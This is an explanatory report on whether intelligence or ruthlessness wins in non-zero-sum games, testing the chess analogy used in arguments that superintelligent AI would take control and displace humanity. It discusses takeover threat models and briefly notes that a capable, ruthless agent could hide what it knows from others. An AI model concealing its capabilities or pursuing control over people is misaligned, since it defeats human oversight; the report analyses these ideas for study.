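# Does intelligence or ruthlessness win when the game is not zero-sum?

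## The claim and its terms

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would endanger humanity often include a comparison with board games. Computer programs play chess and Go far better than any person, and they never ease off against a weaker opponent. By analogy, a machine that surpassed people at everything would beat them just as surely in the world at large. But chess and Go are zero-sum games, in which one side can win only if the other loses. Much of life is not zero-sum. For example, two traders can both profit from a deal, and two armies can both be ruined by a war. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do, provides the terms for asking what intelligence and ruthlessness are worth in such situations.

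### The inference from chess

In a March 2023 essay in TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, compared humanity facing an opposed superhuman intelligence to a ten-year-old playing against Stockfish 15, a version of one of the strongest chess programs. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect superintelligent systems to defeat people in a conflict as easily as chess programs defeat the best human players.

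The fullest statement of the claim is in *The Problem*, a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work. Its example is the chess engine Stockfish. Nothing an opponent does will make Stockfish go easy out of fairness or mercy, and it captures pieces because captures help it win, not out of hatred. MIRI then makes the inference at issue here, that just as Stockfish is "ruthlessly effective" in chess, an AI that automated all the key aspects of human intelligence would be ruthlessly effective in the real world. The paper also quotes Stuart Russell, whose AI textbook is a standard one, describing the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people.

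It is hard to dispute that computer programs beat the best humans at chess and Go. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a forum post, gives the chess program a rating of 3700 against a human record of 2882, which implies odds of roughly 100 to 1 against the best human player at his peak. According to MIRI, Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The forum post adds that Stockfish still beats everyone even though it misjudges certain blocked positions that a beginner can see are drawn, so an AI would not need to be better than people at every task to win what the post calls "a fight for control of the future".

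Most of these statements concern a fight that has already begun. Yudkowsky writes of an *opposed* intelligence, and the chess comparison in the 2025 book is about who would win a conflict that its authors think nearly inevitable. MIRI has separate reasons for expecting that conflict, which concern competition for resources and are part of the full argument about AI.

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* asked whether cleverer animals generally get the better of less clever ones. Its author doubted it, since chimpanzees live alongside leopards and are fairly often killed by them. In the comments, Steve Phelps, co-author of a review of game theory and evolution, objected to using chess and Go as models. Those games have two players with exactly opposite interests, he wrote, whereas most real interactions are better modelled as repeated games in which both sides can gain or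 both can lose. His examples came from a single model, known as Hawk-Dove or Chicken. In some populations peaceful animals persist alongside aggressive ones, and a driver who visibly gives up the ability to swerve can force a more thoughtful driver off the road. Phelps concluded that "stupid can beat smart" because a policy with fewer choices takes less thinking to carry out.

Phelps gave no evidence for the word "most". Even if he is right, a few chess-like interactions could matter more than all the rest. His examples show only that the clever or aggressive party *can* fail to win. How often that party fails, and by how much, depends on the details of the game.

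### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

*Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter (Osborne, 2004), defines a game by its players, the actions open to each of them, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. The players may be people, firms, states, or animals competing for a carcass. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, by that player's own standard. For some purposes only the order of the numbers matters. In Osborne's example, payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 100, 0 and −2. The sizes of the payoffs also matter when we add them up over many encounters or average them over uncertain outcomes, and they will matter in this report.

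In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Osborne's example is Matching Pennies. Two people each show one side of a coin; if the sides match, the second pays the first a dollar, and if they differ, the first pays the second a dollar. No outcome is better for both players than any other, so they have nothing to negotiate about. Chess is also zero-sum if a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In a non-zero-sum game, some outcomes are better for both players than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built the theory around zero-sum games in the 1940s, and John Nash extended it to non-zero-sum games in the 1950s.

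A best response is the choice that gives a player the best outcome, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of choices in which each is a best response to the others, so no player could do better by changing their choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have several. In Osborne's account, the idea rests on the strong assumption that players choose rationally and that long experience with the game has given each of them correct beliefs about what the others will do. Against a newcomer, or a player who makes mistakes, the equilibrium choice may not be the best one.

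In Osborne's basic model, players choose once, at the same time, and each play of the game is treated in isolation. In a repeated game, the same players meet again and can base their actions on what happened before, so they can reward each other or retaliate. Phelps meant this kind of game when he called real interactions "repeated".

### Two payoff tables

The running examples are two non-zero-sum games, Hawk-Dove and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2025), in *Serious Games*, included both among the three evolutionary models they picked from thirteen for studying relations between humans and AI.

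The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the Hawk-Dove game in 1973 to explain why animals so often settle contests without serious injury. Two players want the same prize, and each either fights ("Hawk") or yields ("Dove"). The prize adds 4 to a player's payoff and an injury subtracts 10. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff of the player choosing the row.

| Hawk-Dove | Other fights | Other yields |
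|---|---|---|
| Fight | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| Yield | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or getting hurt, for an average of (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter takes the whole prize. If both yield, they share the prize or toss a coin for it, for an average of 2 each.

The best response is always to do the opposite of the other player. Against a fighter, a player gets 0 by yielding and −3 by fighting; against a yielder, a player gets 4 by fighting and 2 by yielding. There are therefore two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in each of them one player fights and the other yields. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which they are the one who fights, and the table doesn't determine which will occur. The same structure is called Chicken when the players are drivers on a collision course, where driving straight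 is fighting and swerving is yielding.

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story of two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can go free by informing on the other. In the game, each player either cooperates or defects.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player does better by defecting whether the other cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation. In Osborne's commercial example, two firms earn $1,000 each if both charge a high price and $600 each if both charge a low one, but a firm that undercuts a high-priced rival earns $1,200 while the rival loses $200.

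The two games differ in which choices reduce the players' combined payoff. In Hawk-Dove, that payoff is −6 if both players fight and 4 otherwise, so unless both fight they are only dividing a fixed prize, and their one common interest is in avoiding that fight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the combined payoff is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect, so each defection reduces the total, whoever commits it. The games also differ in the worse reply to an aggressive opponent, which is to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to fight back in Hawk-Dove.

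Osborne repeatedly warns that whether either table fits a real situation depends on what the parties want. For example, analysts often describe an arms race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is a different game if each country would rather stay unarmed as long as its rival does, because weapons are expensive. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium.

### Four senses of dominance

Saying that one party "dominates" another can mean at least four things. The first two coincide in a single game of chess, which makes them easy to confuse elsewhere.

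*Outscoring* means getting more than the particular party one is dealing with. In Hawk-Dove, a player who fights outscores one who yields by 4 to 0.

*Total success* is getting the highest sum over all one's dealings. Suppose four players meet in pairs and play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each partner. One of them always defects. The other three cooperate with a partner until that partner defects, and from then on defect against that partner. The constant defector gets 5 points in the first round of each pairing and 1 in each of the remaining nine, so it outscores every partner by 14 to 9. But it comes last overall with 42, because each of the others gets 9 against the defector and 30 with each of the two remaining partners, for a total of 69. If each pair plays only one round, the defector comes first with 15 and the others get 6 each.

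*Displacement* means growing as a share of a population until rivals disappear. Suppose one strain of bacteria triples each generation and another doubles, in a dish with room for a fixed number of cells. If the faster strain begins as 1 percent of the population, it will make up about 97 percent after twenty generations. This happens even if neither strain attacks the other.

*Control* is the power to decide what others get, regardless of what they do. A parent who hands out ten sweets to a child who has no say has control, even after giving away all ten. Neither player has control in a single round of the two games above. In Hawk-Dove, a player who fights can limit the other to at most 0, but the other still chooses between 0 and −3.

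The first two senses coincide in a single zero-sum game because each player's payoff is always the negative of the other's. A player's lead is therefore always twice their own payoff, and a choice that raises one raises the other. In Hawk-Dove, the two senses can conflict. Against an opponent who is certain to fight, a player who cares about the gap will fight too, because fighting leaves both players with −3, while yielding leaves the player 4 behind. A player who cares about their own payoff will yield, because 0 is better than −3.

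The two sides of the dispute about AI mean partly different things by "winning." MIRI predicts that machines would take control and that humanity would then die out, which is control followed by displacement. Phelps's driver only outscores one opponent. His mixed populations involve displacement that stops before it is complete, but neither of his examples includes a party that can dictate terms.

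Game theorists use the term *dominant strategy* in a different sense, for an action that is better for a player than any alternative, whatever the others do. Defecting is a dominant strategy in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players defect, they get 1 each, and neither dominates the other in any of the four senses. Hawk-Dove has no dominant strategy.

### Capability and ruthlessness

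"Smarter and more ruthless" combines two properties, and an agent can have either without the other. Capability is skill at finding good actions by searching, using information and predicting what others will do. Ruthlessness is readiness to exploit, deceive, threaten or harm others whenever doing so seems advantageous, without regard for their payoff.

A program that defects in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma needs only one line of code. It doesn't model its partner or look anything up, yet it is as exploitative as the game permits. A player who can predict almost perfectly which partners will cooperate, and who cooperates with them, is far more capable and far less ruthless. This player earns 3 points each time, when defecting would have earned 5.

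The tables count only what players obtain for themselves. To include regard for others, suppose that a player values each point its partner gets at some fraction *w* of a point of its own. A ruthless player has a *w* of zero and no scruples about means. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better once *w* exceeds two-thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so cooperating is better once *w* exceeds one quarter. Between those two values, the player does best by doing the opposite of its partner, as in Hawk-Dove.

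Ruthlessness in this sense requires only indifference to others, not cruelty. MIRI compares the likely attitude of a superintelligent system towards people to that of builders towards the crabgrass on a construction site. A player with a negative *w*, who would accept a loss to see others suffer, is spiteful rather than ruthless. A ruthless player is not always aggressive either. In Hawk-Dove, it yields when it knows that its opponent will fight, because it would lose 3 by fighting. Knowing what the opponent will do takes capability, and a ruthless player with little of it will pick fights that it should have avoided.

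Chess can't separate the effects of intelligence from those of ruthlessness, because any improvement in one side's prospects worsens the other's by the same amount. A kind master who is trying to win has reason to play the same moves as a callous one of equal skill. When the gap in skill is extreme, the stronger player essentially always wins. titotal's *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* gives the example of childhood games against a father who could play blindfolded. The stronger player can be kind by starting without some pieces, which is the usual remedy, but has to do this before the first move.

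## What skill, information and extra options are worth when a game is not zero-sum

### The minimax theorem

Being better at chess never hurts a player, and the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, explains why. It covers games with two players, finitely many actions and exactly opposed interests. Each such game has a *value*, an average payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can stop the first from exceeding. Players may have to randomize between actions to reach it, so that the opponent has no pattern to exploit.

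In one version of Matching Pennies, the stakes are unequal. Ann and Bob each show a coin. If both show heads, Bob pays Ann $3; if both show tails, he pays her $1; if the coins differ, she pays him $2. The game favors Bob, although it looks fair. He can show heads at random three times in eight. When Ann shows heads, she then wins $3 with probability 3/8 and loses $2 with probability 5/8, for an average loss of 12.5 cents. When she shows tails, she loses $2 with probability 3/8 and wins $1 with probability 5/8, again losing 12.5 cents on average. Her average loss is the same whichever side she shows, so no cleverness on her part can reduce it. She can also keep her average loss from exceeding 12.5 cents, whatever Bob does, by showing heads at random three times in eight herself. The value of the game to her is therefore minus 12.5 cents.

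Against an opponent who plays badly, a player can do better than the value of the game. If Bob always shows heads, Ann can win $3 a round by doing the same, while her safe mixture would still lose an average of 12.5 cents. Skill therefore helps a player in a zero-sum game both to find the strategy with the guarantee and to spot an opponent's mistakes.

In a zero-sum game, extra information and extra options can't hurt either. Suppose Ann gains a third action or gets a hint about Bob's coin. She can still play her old strategy, which guarantees her as much as before whatever Bob does, even if he knows about her advantage. A player's equilibrium payoff in a zero-sum game is exactly the most that the player can guarantee, so Ann's payoff at equilibrium cannot fall. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, proved that more information cannot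 hurt a player in a broad class of zero-sum games, including many with infinitely many possible signals and actions.

### Why the guarantee is worth less elsewhere

Half of that argument holds in every game. A new option or new information never lowers the payoff that a player can *secure*, because the player can ignore it. But outside zero-sum games, the secured amount may be far below what the player was getting. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, defecting secures 1 point, while mutual cooperation gives 3. In Hawk-Dove, yielding secures 0, while the better of the two equilibria gives 4. Anything above the secured amount depends on the other player having a reason not to choose the most damaging move, and that reason can disappear.

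Extra options can leave both players worse off. If two players could only cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would get 3. If both can also defect, each will do so in a single round and get 1. Neither can avoid this loss by ignoring the new option, since a lone cooperator gets 0. If only one player can defect, that player gets 5 instead of 3. A player may even benefit from giving up an option that the opponent keeps, like the driver in Phelps's example who can no longer swerve.

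Having several equilibria causes a different problem. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives each player the same payoff, and the strategies are interchangeable, so if Ann plays her part in one equilibrium and Bob plays his part in another, the result is still an equilibrium. Neither is true of Hawk-Dove. If each player plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, both fight and get −3. Skill at finding best responses doesn't prevent this, because fighting is the best response to an opponent who is expected to yield, and each player may expect the other to yield.

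### Information that hurts its owner

The third difference is that opponents may change their behaviour because of what they know about a player. In an example from Osborne, a player loses most of her payoff by becoming better informed. There are two equally likely states. Player 1 chooses T or B without knowing the state, and player 2 chooses L, M or R at the same time. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

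| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, T | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, B | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose first that player 2 doesn't know the state either. If player 1 chooses B, L gives player 2 a certain payoff of 2, while M and R each give her 3 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 1.5. If player 1 chooses T, L gives her 0.2, while M and R each average 0.15. So she chooses L whatever player 1 does. Player 1 can work this out and therefore chooses B, so both get 2.

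Now suppose that player 2 learns the state, and player 1 knows that she has. Whatever player 1 does, her best choice is R in state 1 and M in state 2. Player 1 would then get 0 from B in either state, so he plays T, which gives him 1. Player 2's payoff falls from 2 to 0.3. She could still play L, but that wouldn't get her 2 back, because player 1 has already chosen T, and against T she does better with R or M. Player 1's payoff also falls, from 2 to 1, but it is now higher than hers.

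Knowing the state hurts player 2 only because player 1 believes she knows it. If she learned it without his suspecting, he would still choose B and she would get 3, more than she gets when ignorant. If he thinks she knows the state with probability *p*, B gives him 2(1 − *p*) on average and T gives him 1, so he chooses B as long as *p* is below one half. An informed player 2 therefore gets 3 when *p* is below one half and 0.3 when it is above.

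Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a simpler case from Bassan and colleagues. Two players guess in turn whether a card is red or black, and the second hears the first one's guess. If they guess the same colour, each receives $2. If they differ, the one who is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing. When neither knows the card, the second player names the opposite colour and each wins $3 on average. When both know it, both name the true colour and each receives $2, a third less than when neither knows.

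The same game pays very differently when only one player knows the card. If the first player knows it and the second is aware of this, the second copies the first player's choice and both get $2. If the second player is unaware of it, she names the opposite colour as before and the first gets $6. If only the second player knows the card, she gets $4 on average and the first gets $1, whether or not her knowledge is secret, because the first player has to guess before she does. Knowing the card is worth most here to a player who acts last or whose knowledge is secret.

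These examples compare a player with a less informed version of the same player. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) instead compares two players with identical payoffs, one who knows everything about the conditions they face and one who knows very little. Each decides whether to invest. A player who stays out gets 0. If both invest, each gets the return on the project, and a player who invests alone gets the return minus 1. The return is equally likely to be −1, 0.75 or 2. (The middle figure may be anything between 0.5 and 1.) Player 1 sees the return. Player 2 sees only a signal, which is always bad when the return is −1, always good when it is 2, and equally likely to be good or bad when it is 0.75.

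The game has a single equilibrium, in which player 2 follows her signal and player 1 invests unless the return is −1. They do equally well when the return is −1 or 2. When it is 0.75, player 1 knows that player 2 will join him only half the time. He invests anyway because he averages 0.25 that way and would get nothing by staying out, but he loses when she doesn't join him. Player 2 never invests alone, because player 1 always invests when her signal is good, so she averages 0.375. Over all three cases, she averages about 0.79 a game and he averages 0.75.

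The gap is small and depends on the numbers. Awaya and Krishna also study a version in which the return can take any value, and player 2's signal switches from mostly bad to mostly good around some critical return. The poorly informed player earns more if the switch is sharp enough and the critical return lies between one half and 1. The informed player earns more if the switch is sharp and the critical return is below one half. In their worked example, the informed player also earns more once the signal becomes too blurred. Still, the better informed player can lose by both standards, outscoring the other player and total success.

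Having more information can lower a player's payoff. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) models a spy who can pay for a chance of seeing the opponent's choice. In one of its games, the opponent has two risky strategies and a safe one, and the spy profits only when the opponent takes risks. A small amount of cheap information helps the spy. Past a certain threshold, more information leads the opponent to play safe more often to avoid exploitation, and the spy's payoff falls.

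Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) make the most general claim of this kind in *Value of information in noncooperative games*. They proved that nearly every game can have a negative marginal value of information, unless there are prior limits on how the details of the game may change. In one of their examples, moving first is an advantage, and the second player is worse off for being able to see the first move. Hawk-Dove works this way when the players choose in turn. The first player fights, and the second, who can see this, can do no better than yield.

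### Hiding an advantage or giving it up

All of this shows that capability can hurt, but not that it usually does. The theorem of Bertschinger and colleagues proves that harmful changes in information exist. It doesn't prove that most of the changes people actually experience are harmful. In the other examples, somebody chose the payoffs to bring out the effect. Nobody has counted how often knowledge backfires in markets or diplomacy, and it would be hard to do.

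Most of the harm also requires that others know about the advantage. In Osborne's game and in the card game, the best position is to know something that nobody suspects you of knowing. A capable agent may be able to arrange that, and a ruthless one would have no scruples about it. But the knowledge gets harder to hide the more it is used. In Osborne's game, a player 1 who keeps choosing B and getting 0 will soon infer that player 2 is informed.

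Player 2 would rather be ignorant and get 2 than be informed and get 0.3, so she would refuse the information if player 1 could see her refuse it. Simply telling him she is ignorant would not be enough. An informed player 2 also wants player 1 to choose B and would make the same claim, so he has no reason to believe it. An agent with a reputation for cleverness may find it especially difficult to convince others that it hasn't worked something out.

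Some kinds of learning are much less likely to backfire. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) considers players who learn more about their own preferences. They might discover that two versions of an action, which they had treated as equivalent, are not equally good for them. According to the paper, such learning produces gains on average, even if the game was zero-sum at first, and may uncover outcomes that both sides prefer. For example, two cooks fighting over an orange are in a zero-sum game until one realizes that she only needs the peel.

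### A simple imitator that is hard to outscore

*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) reports an experiment in which people played a Cournot duopoly against computer programs. In this game, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. On average, the people easily beat every program but one. The exception needed almost no knowledge of the game, because it just copied whichever player had done best in the previous round.

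*Unbeatable imitation* (2012), the published version of the analysis, studies a rule called "imitate-if-better". The imitator copies the opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. The opponent has unlimited patience, makes no mistakes and knows exactly what the imitator will do in every future round. The game must have a finite number of actions and be symmetric, meaning that both players have the same actions and the same payoffs from them. The theorem is that such an opponent can build up an unlimited lead if and only if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, which is a set of actions in which each one is outscored by another in the set.

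In rock-paper-scissors, an imitator who starts with rock loses to paper, copies it, loses to scissors, copies that, and loses to rock, so the opponent wins every round. In a game without such a cycle, the imitator eventually copies an action that nothing outscores and keeps playing it.

A companion paper, *Once Beaten, Never Again* (2012), gives a tighter limit for a smaller class of games. In any symmetric game with two actions, the opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest possible gap in a single round, however long they play. If the opponent outscores the imitator by playing *x* against *y*, the imitator switches to *x*. To extend that lead, the opponent would need *y* to outscore *x*, but *x* has just outscored *y*. The same limit holds for several standard economic models with many actions, including Cournot duopoly with linear demand, contributions to a public good and the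 use of a shared resource such as a fishery.

Both running examples have two actions, so the limit is 5 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 4 in Hawk-Dove. But the limit applies only to the gap between the players' scores, and the imitator may do terribly by other standards. Suppose the imitator begins Hawk-Dove by yielding and the opponent fights. The opponent wins the first round 4 to 0, then both fight and lose 3 points each in every later round. After ten rounds, the opponent has −23 and the imitator −27. If the opponent had yielded throughout, each would have 20. An opponent who cares about her own total will therefore yield, at least until the last round.

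Something similar is true of all symmetric two-player games, with or without cycles. If each player is scored by how far their payoff exceeds their opponent's, the game becomes zero-sum, and by symmetry its value is zero. The minimax theorem then guarantees that each player has a strategy that no opponent can outscore on average. In rock-paper-scissors that strategy is to choose at random, in Hawk-Dove it is to always fight, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is to always defect. The logic of chess therefore carries over to who outscores whom, but a player who follows it may end up with a much lower total payoff.

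Copying selectively is important. *Once Beaten, Never Again* contrasts its imitator, imitate-if-better, with tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move whether or not that move was successful. In one three-action game, an opponent who cycles through the actions in order gains 10 points on tit-for-tat every third round and loses only 1 in each of the other two. Imitate-if-better avoids these repeated losses because once it has adopted the best of the three actions, it keeps playing it.

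Imitators can also do better than players who think more. Duersch and colleagues cite earlier work by Schipper on a market where some firms imitate and others choose the most profitable output given what their rivals produced last time. In that work, the imitators earn strictly more in the long run. At any price above cost, a firm that sells more than its rival earns more, so copying pushes output up. The calculating firms respond by producing less, which leaves the imitators a larger share of the market.

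Tsakas (2014), in *Beatable Imitation in Symmetric Games with Perturbed Payoffs*, found a weakness in the theorem, which assumes that an imitator who ties with the opponent keeps its current action. If payoffs vary at random, even by tiny amounts, a tie becomes a narrow win or loss, and the imitator will sometimes copy an action that is no better than its own. A patient opponent can use these accidents repeatedly to lead the imitator back, step by step, to an action she can exploit. Such small disturbances don't help the opponent in Hawk-Dove or the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they would have to reverse a gap of 4 or 5 points.

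The theorem's symmetry requirement is a more serious limitation for arguments about contests between unequal parties. An imitator can copy only the actions available to it, so the theorem does not apply when the opponent has an action the imitator lacks, such as using a particular weapon or technology.

### Self-play in Diplomacy and Overcooked

Game-playing AI ran into the limits of the minimax theorem in practice. Many of the strongest programs learned by *self-play*, gradually improving by playing against copies of themselves. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is a sound way to prepare for strangers, because if it reaches an equilibrium strategy, that strategy secures the value of the game against anyone, including people whose style the program has never met. With more players or partly shared interests, an equilibrium among copies doesn't guarantee this. It may be one convention among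 many, like driving on the left, and strangers may follow a different one.

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, allowed a direct comparison between two-player and seven-player play. In the standard game, seven players compete for territory, and none can get far without support from others. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA without any human games. It became better than the best people at a two-player version. In the seven-player game without negotiation, self-play led it to a style incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and suggested that self-play alone might not be enough to reach superhuman strength.

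Meta's next well-known program, Cicero, therefore learned from people. It could negotiate in English and planned its moves while staying close to what a model of human players predicted. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports 40 games in an anonymous online league. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

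In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a single score, so their interests are identical. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2019) found that programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, because they had come to rely on a partner who behaved exactly as they did. A program trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, worked better with real people.

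DORA and the Overcooked programs failed because they lacked the ability to predict partners unlike themselves. Their failures differ from Osborne's example, in which information itself was harmful. Researchers soon found ways to supply the missing ability. Strouse, McKee, Botvinick and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an Overcooked program with a varied group of artificial partners, including half-trained ones that played like beginners. It scored higher with people than programs trained by ordinary self-play or with a model of human behaviour did.

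By 2025 even ordinary self-play had become more useful for this purpose. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a program with a single partner but varied the kitchen, using billions of automatically generated layouts. Conventions that worked in only one kitchen were of little use, so the program learned more general habits of cooperation. It worked better with people than competing methods did, without having seen any human play.

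## How far aggression spreads in a population

Aggression can spread through a population without anyone choosing it. Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members each follow a fixed strategy, as an animal follows an inherited habit. A payoff here is an addition to the number of offspring an individual leaves. Offspring use their parent's strategy, so strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Since nobody has to reason or even know that there is a game, the theory can show how aggression affects reproductive success without help from intelligence, and whether aggressive types eventually displace peaceful ones.

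### The price of fighting

Suppose pairs meet at random to play Hawk-Dove in a population where a share *x* are Hawks, who always fight, and the rest are Doves, who always yield. With a prize worth 4 and an injury worth −10, as before, a Hawk averages −3*x* + 4(1 − *x*) = 4 − 7*x* and a Dove averages 2(1 − *x*) = 2 − 2*x*.

The usual rule for how the shares change is the replicator equation, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, set out together with its main alternatives. Each type grows at a rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. With two types, the share of Hawks changes at the rate

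d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(Hawk's payoff − Dove's payoff) = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 5*x*).

Hawks earn more than Doves when they make up less than 40% of the population, and less when they exceed that share. Any mixture therefore ends up at 40% Hawks, where both types earn 1.2. If everyone were a Dove, everyone would earn 2, but that population wouldn't last, because the first Hawk would earn 4.

Hawks outscore Doves 4 to 0 whenever they meet. At equilibrium, Hawks still do no better overall than Doves, because their losses in fights with each other offset their gains from Doves. Hawks therefore replace only some of the Doves.

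When a prize is worth *V* and an injury means a loss of *C*, a Hawk's advantage over a Dove is (*V* − *xC*)/2, where *x* is the share of Hawks. If *C* is greater than *V*, the advantage disappears when that share reaches *V*/*C*. If *C* is smaller, the advantage never disappears and Hawks take over completely. The table shows the result for a prize worth 4.

| Cost of an injury | Final share of Hawks | Average payoff |
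|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4% | 1.92 |

When an injury reduces the payoff by only 2, fighting is the better response to both Hawks and Doves, and the payoffs rank in the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone fights and earns half as much as they would in a population of Doves. Phelps's point that peaceful animals can persist alongside aggressive ones therefore holds only if the loss from an injury exceeds the value of the prize. When it does, more dangerous weapons leave everyone better off because fewer individuals use them.

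Contests in which nobody can get hurt can also be wasteful. If the animal that holds out longer wins, both lose the time they spend waiting. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, showed that no fixed waiting time is stable in such a contest, since a rival could always wait slightly longer. The stable solution is to wait for a random time, usually short but occasionally very long. If the prize is worth 4, each contestant then loses an average of 2 by waiting and wins an average of 2, so neither gains anything on average.

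### Strategies that resist invasion

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a strategy S as stable if, for every alternative M, either S does better than M against S, or the two do equally well against S and S does better than M against M. Performance against S comes first because a rare newcomer almost always meets players using S.

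In Hawk-Dove, when an injury lowers the payoff by 10, fighting at random 40% of the time passes this test, while always fighting and always yielding both fail. Every strategy earns an average of 1.2 against the random fighter, so the tie-break applies. Against a Hawk, the random fighter averages −1.2, while another Hawk would get −3. Against a Dove, the random fighter averages 2.8, while another Dove would get 2.

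Being stable doesn't make a strategy good for the population. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only evolutionarily stable strategy is to defect.

### Retaliators, bullies and owners

Many male snakes wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks don't attack a rival who turns away and exposes his side. The accepted explanation for such restraint was that it benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could benefit the individual.

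"The Logic of Animal Conflict," a 1973 paper by John Maynard Smith and George Price, simulated contests between two equally strong animals. The animals took turns, and on each turn could use conventional tactics, use dangerous tactics or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury, and gained up to 20 for finishing quickly if uninjured. Each animal followed one of five strategies. A Mouse never uses dangerous tactics and flees from them. A Hawk always uses them. A Bully attacks but backs down if the opponent keeps fighting back. A Retaliator uses dangerous tactics only in reply to them. A Prober-Retaliator does the same, but also attacks unprovoked about one time in twenty and continues only if the opponent doesn't hit back.

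The computer ran 2,000 contests for each pairing. Each column below gives the average payoffs, rounded to whole points, in a population almost entirely of one type.

| | Among Mice | Among Hawks | Among Bullies | Among Retaliators | Among Prober-Retaliators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29 | 20 | 20 | 29 | 17 |
| Hawk | 80 | −20 | 75 | −18 | −19 |
| Bully | 80 | 5 | 42 | 12 | 11 |
| Retaliator | 29 | −22 | 57 | 29 | 23 |
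| Prober-Retaliator | 57 | −20 | 59 | 27 | 22 |

Hawks do very well among Mice, but among Retaliators they score lower than any other type. A population of Hawks isn't stable either, because Mice and Bullies do better in it than Hawks do. So restraint can benefit an individual, but only if that individual is also ready to retaliate.

In a population of Retaliators, no strategy does better than Retaliator, but Mouse does equally well, so Mice can become more common by chance. Once Mice exceed 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators and become the main type. Prober-Retaliator is closer than Hawk to ruthlessness as defined earlier, because it attacks when it seems likely to gain, whereas Hawk keeps fighting opponents who fight back. Prober-Retaliator benefits from probing only while enough of its victims don't retaliate.

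Moderate changes to the numbers didn't affect the general result, but very large ones did. If each dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, striking first would be advantageous and Hawk would become stable. Hawk would also win if retreating were as harmful as being injured, as it might be for an animal whose reproduction depends on a single fight.

Animals can also avoid fights by following a convention. When both contestants know which of them found the prize first, they can play a strategy called Bourgeois, in which the finder, or owner, fights and the other, the intruder, yields. In Hawk-Dove with an injury cost of 10, two Bourgeois players never fight, and each averages 2 if each is the owner half the time. A Hawk among them gets 4 from intruders and −3 from owners, for an average of 0.5, and a Dove averages 1. Neither can invade, so the population keeps its average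 of 2. A population of Doves also averages 2, but Hawks would soon invade and lower it.

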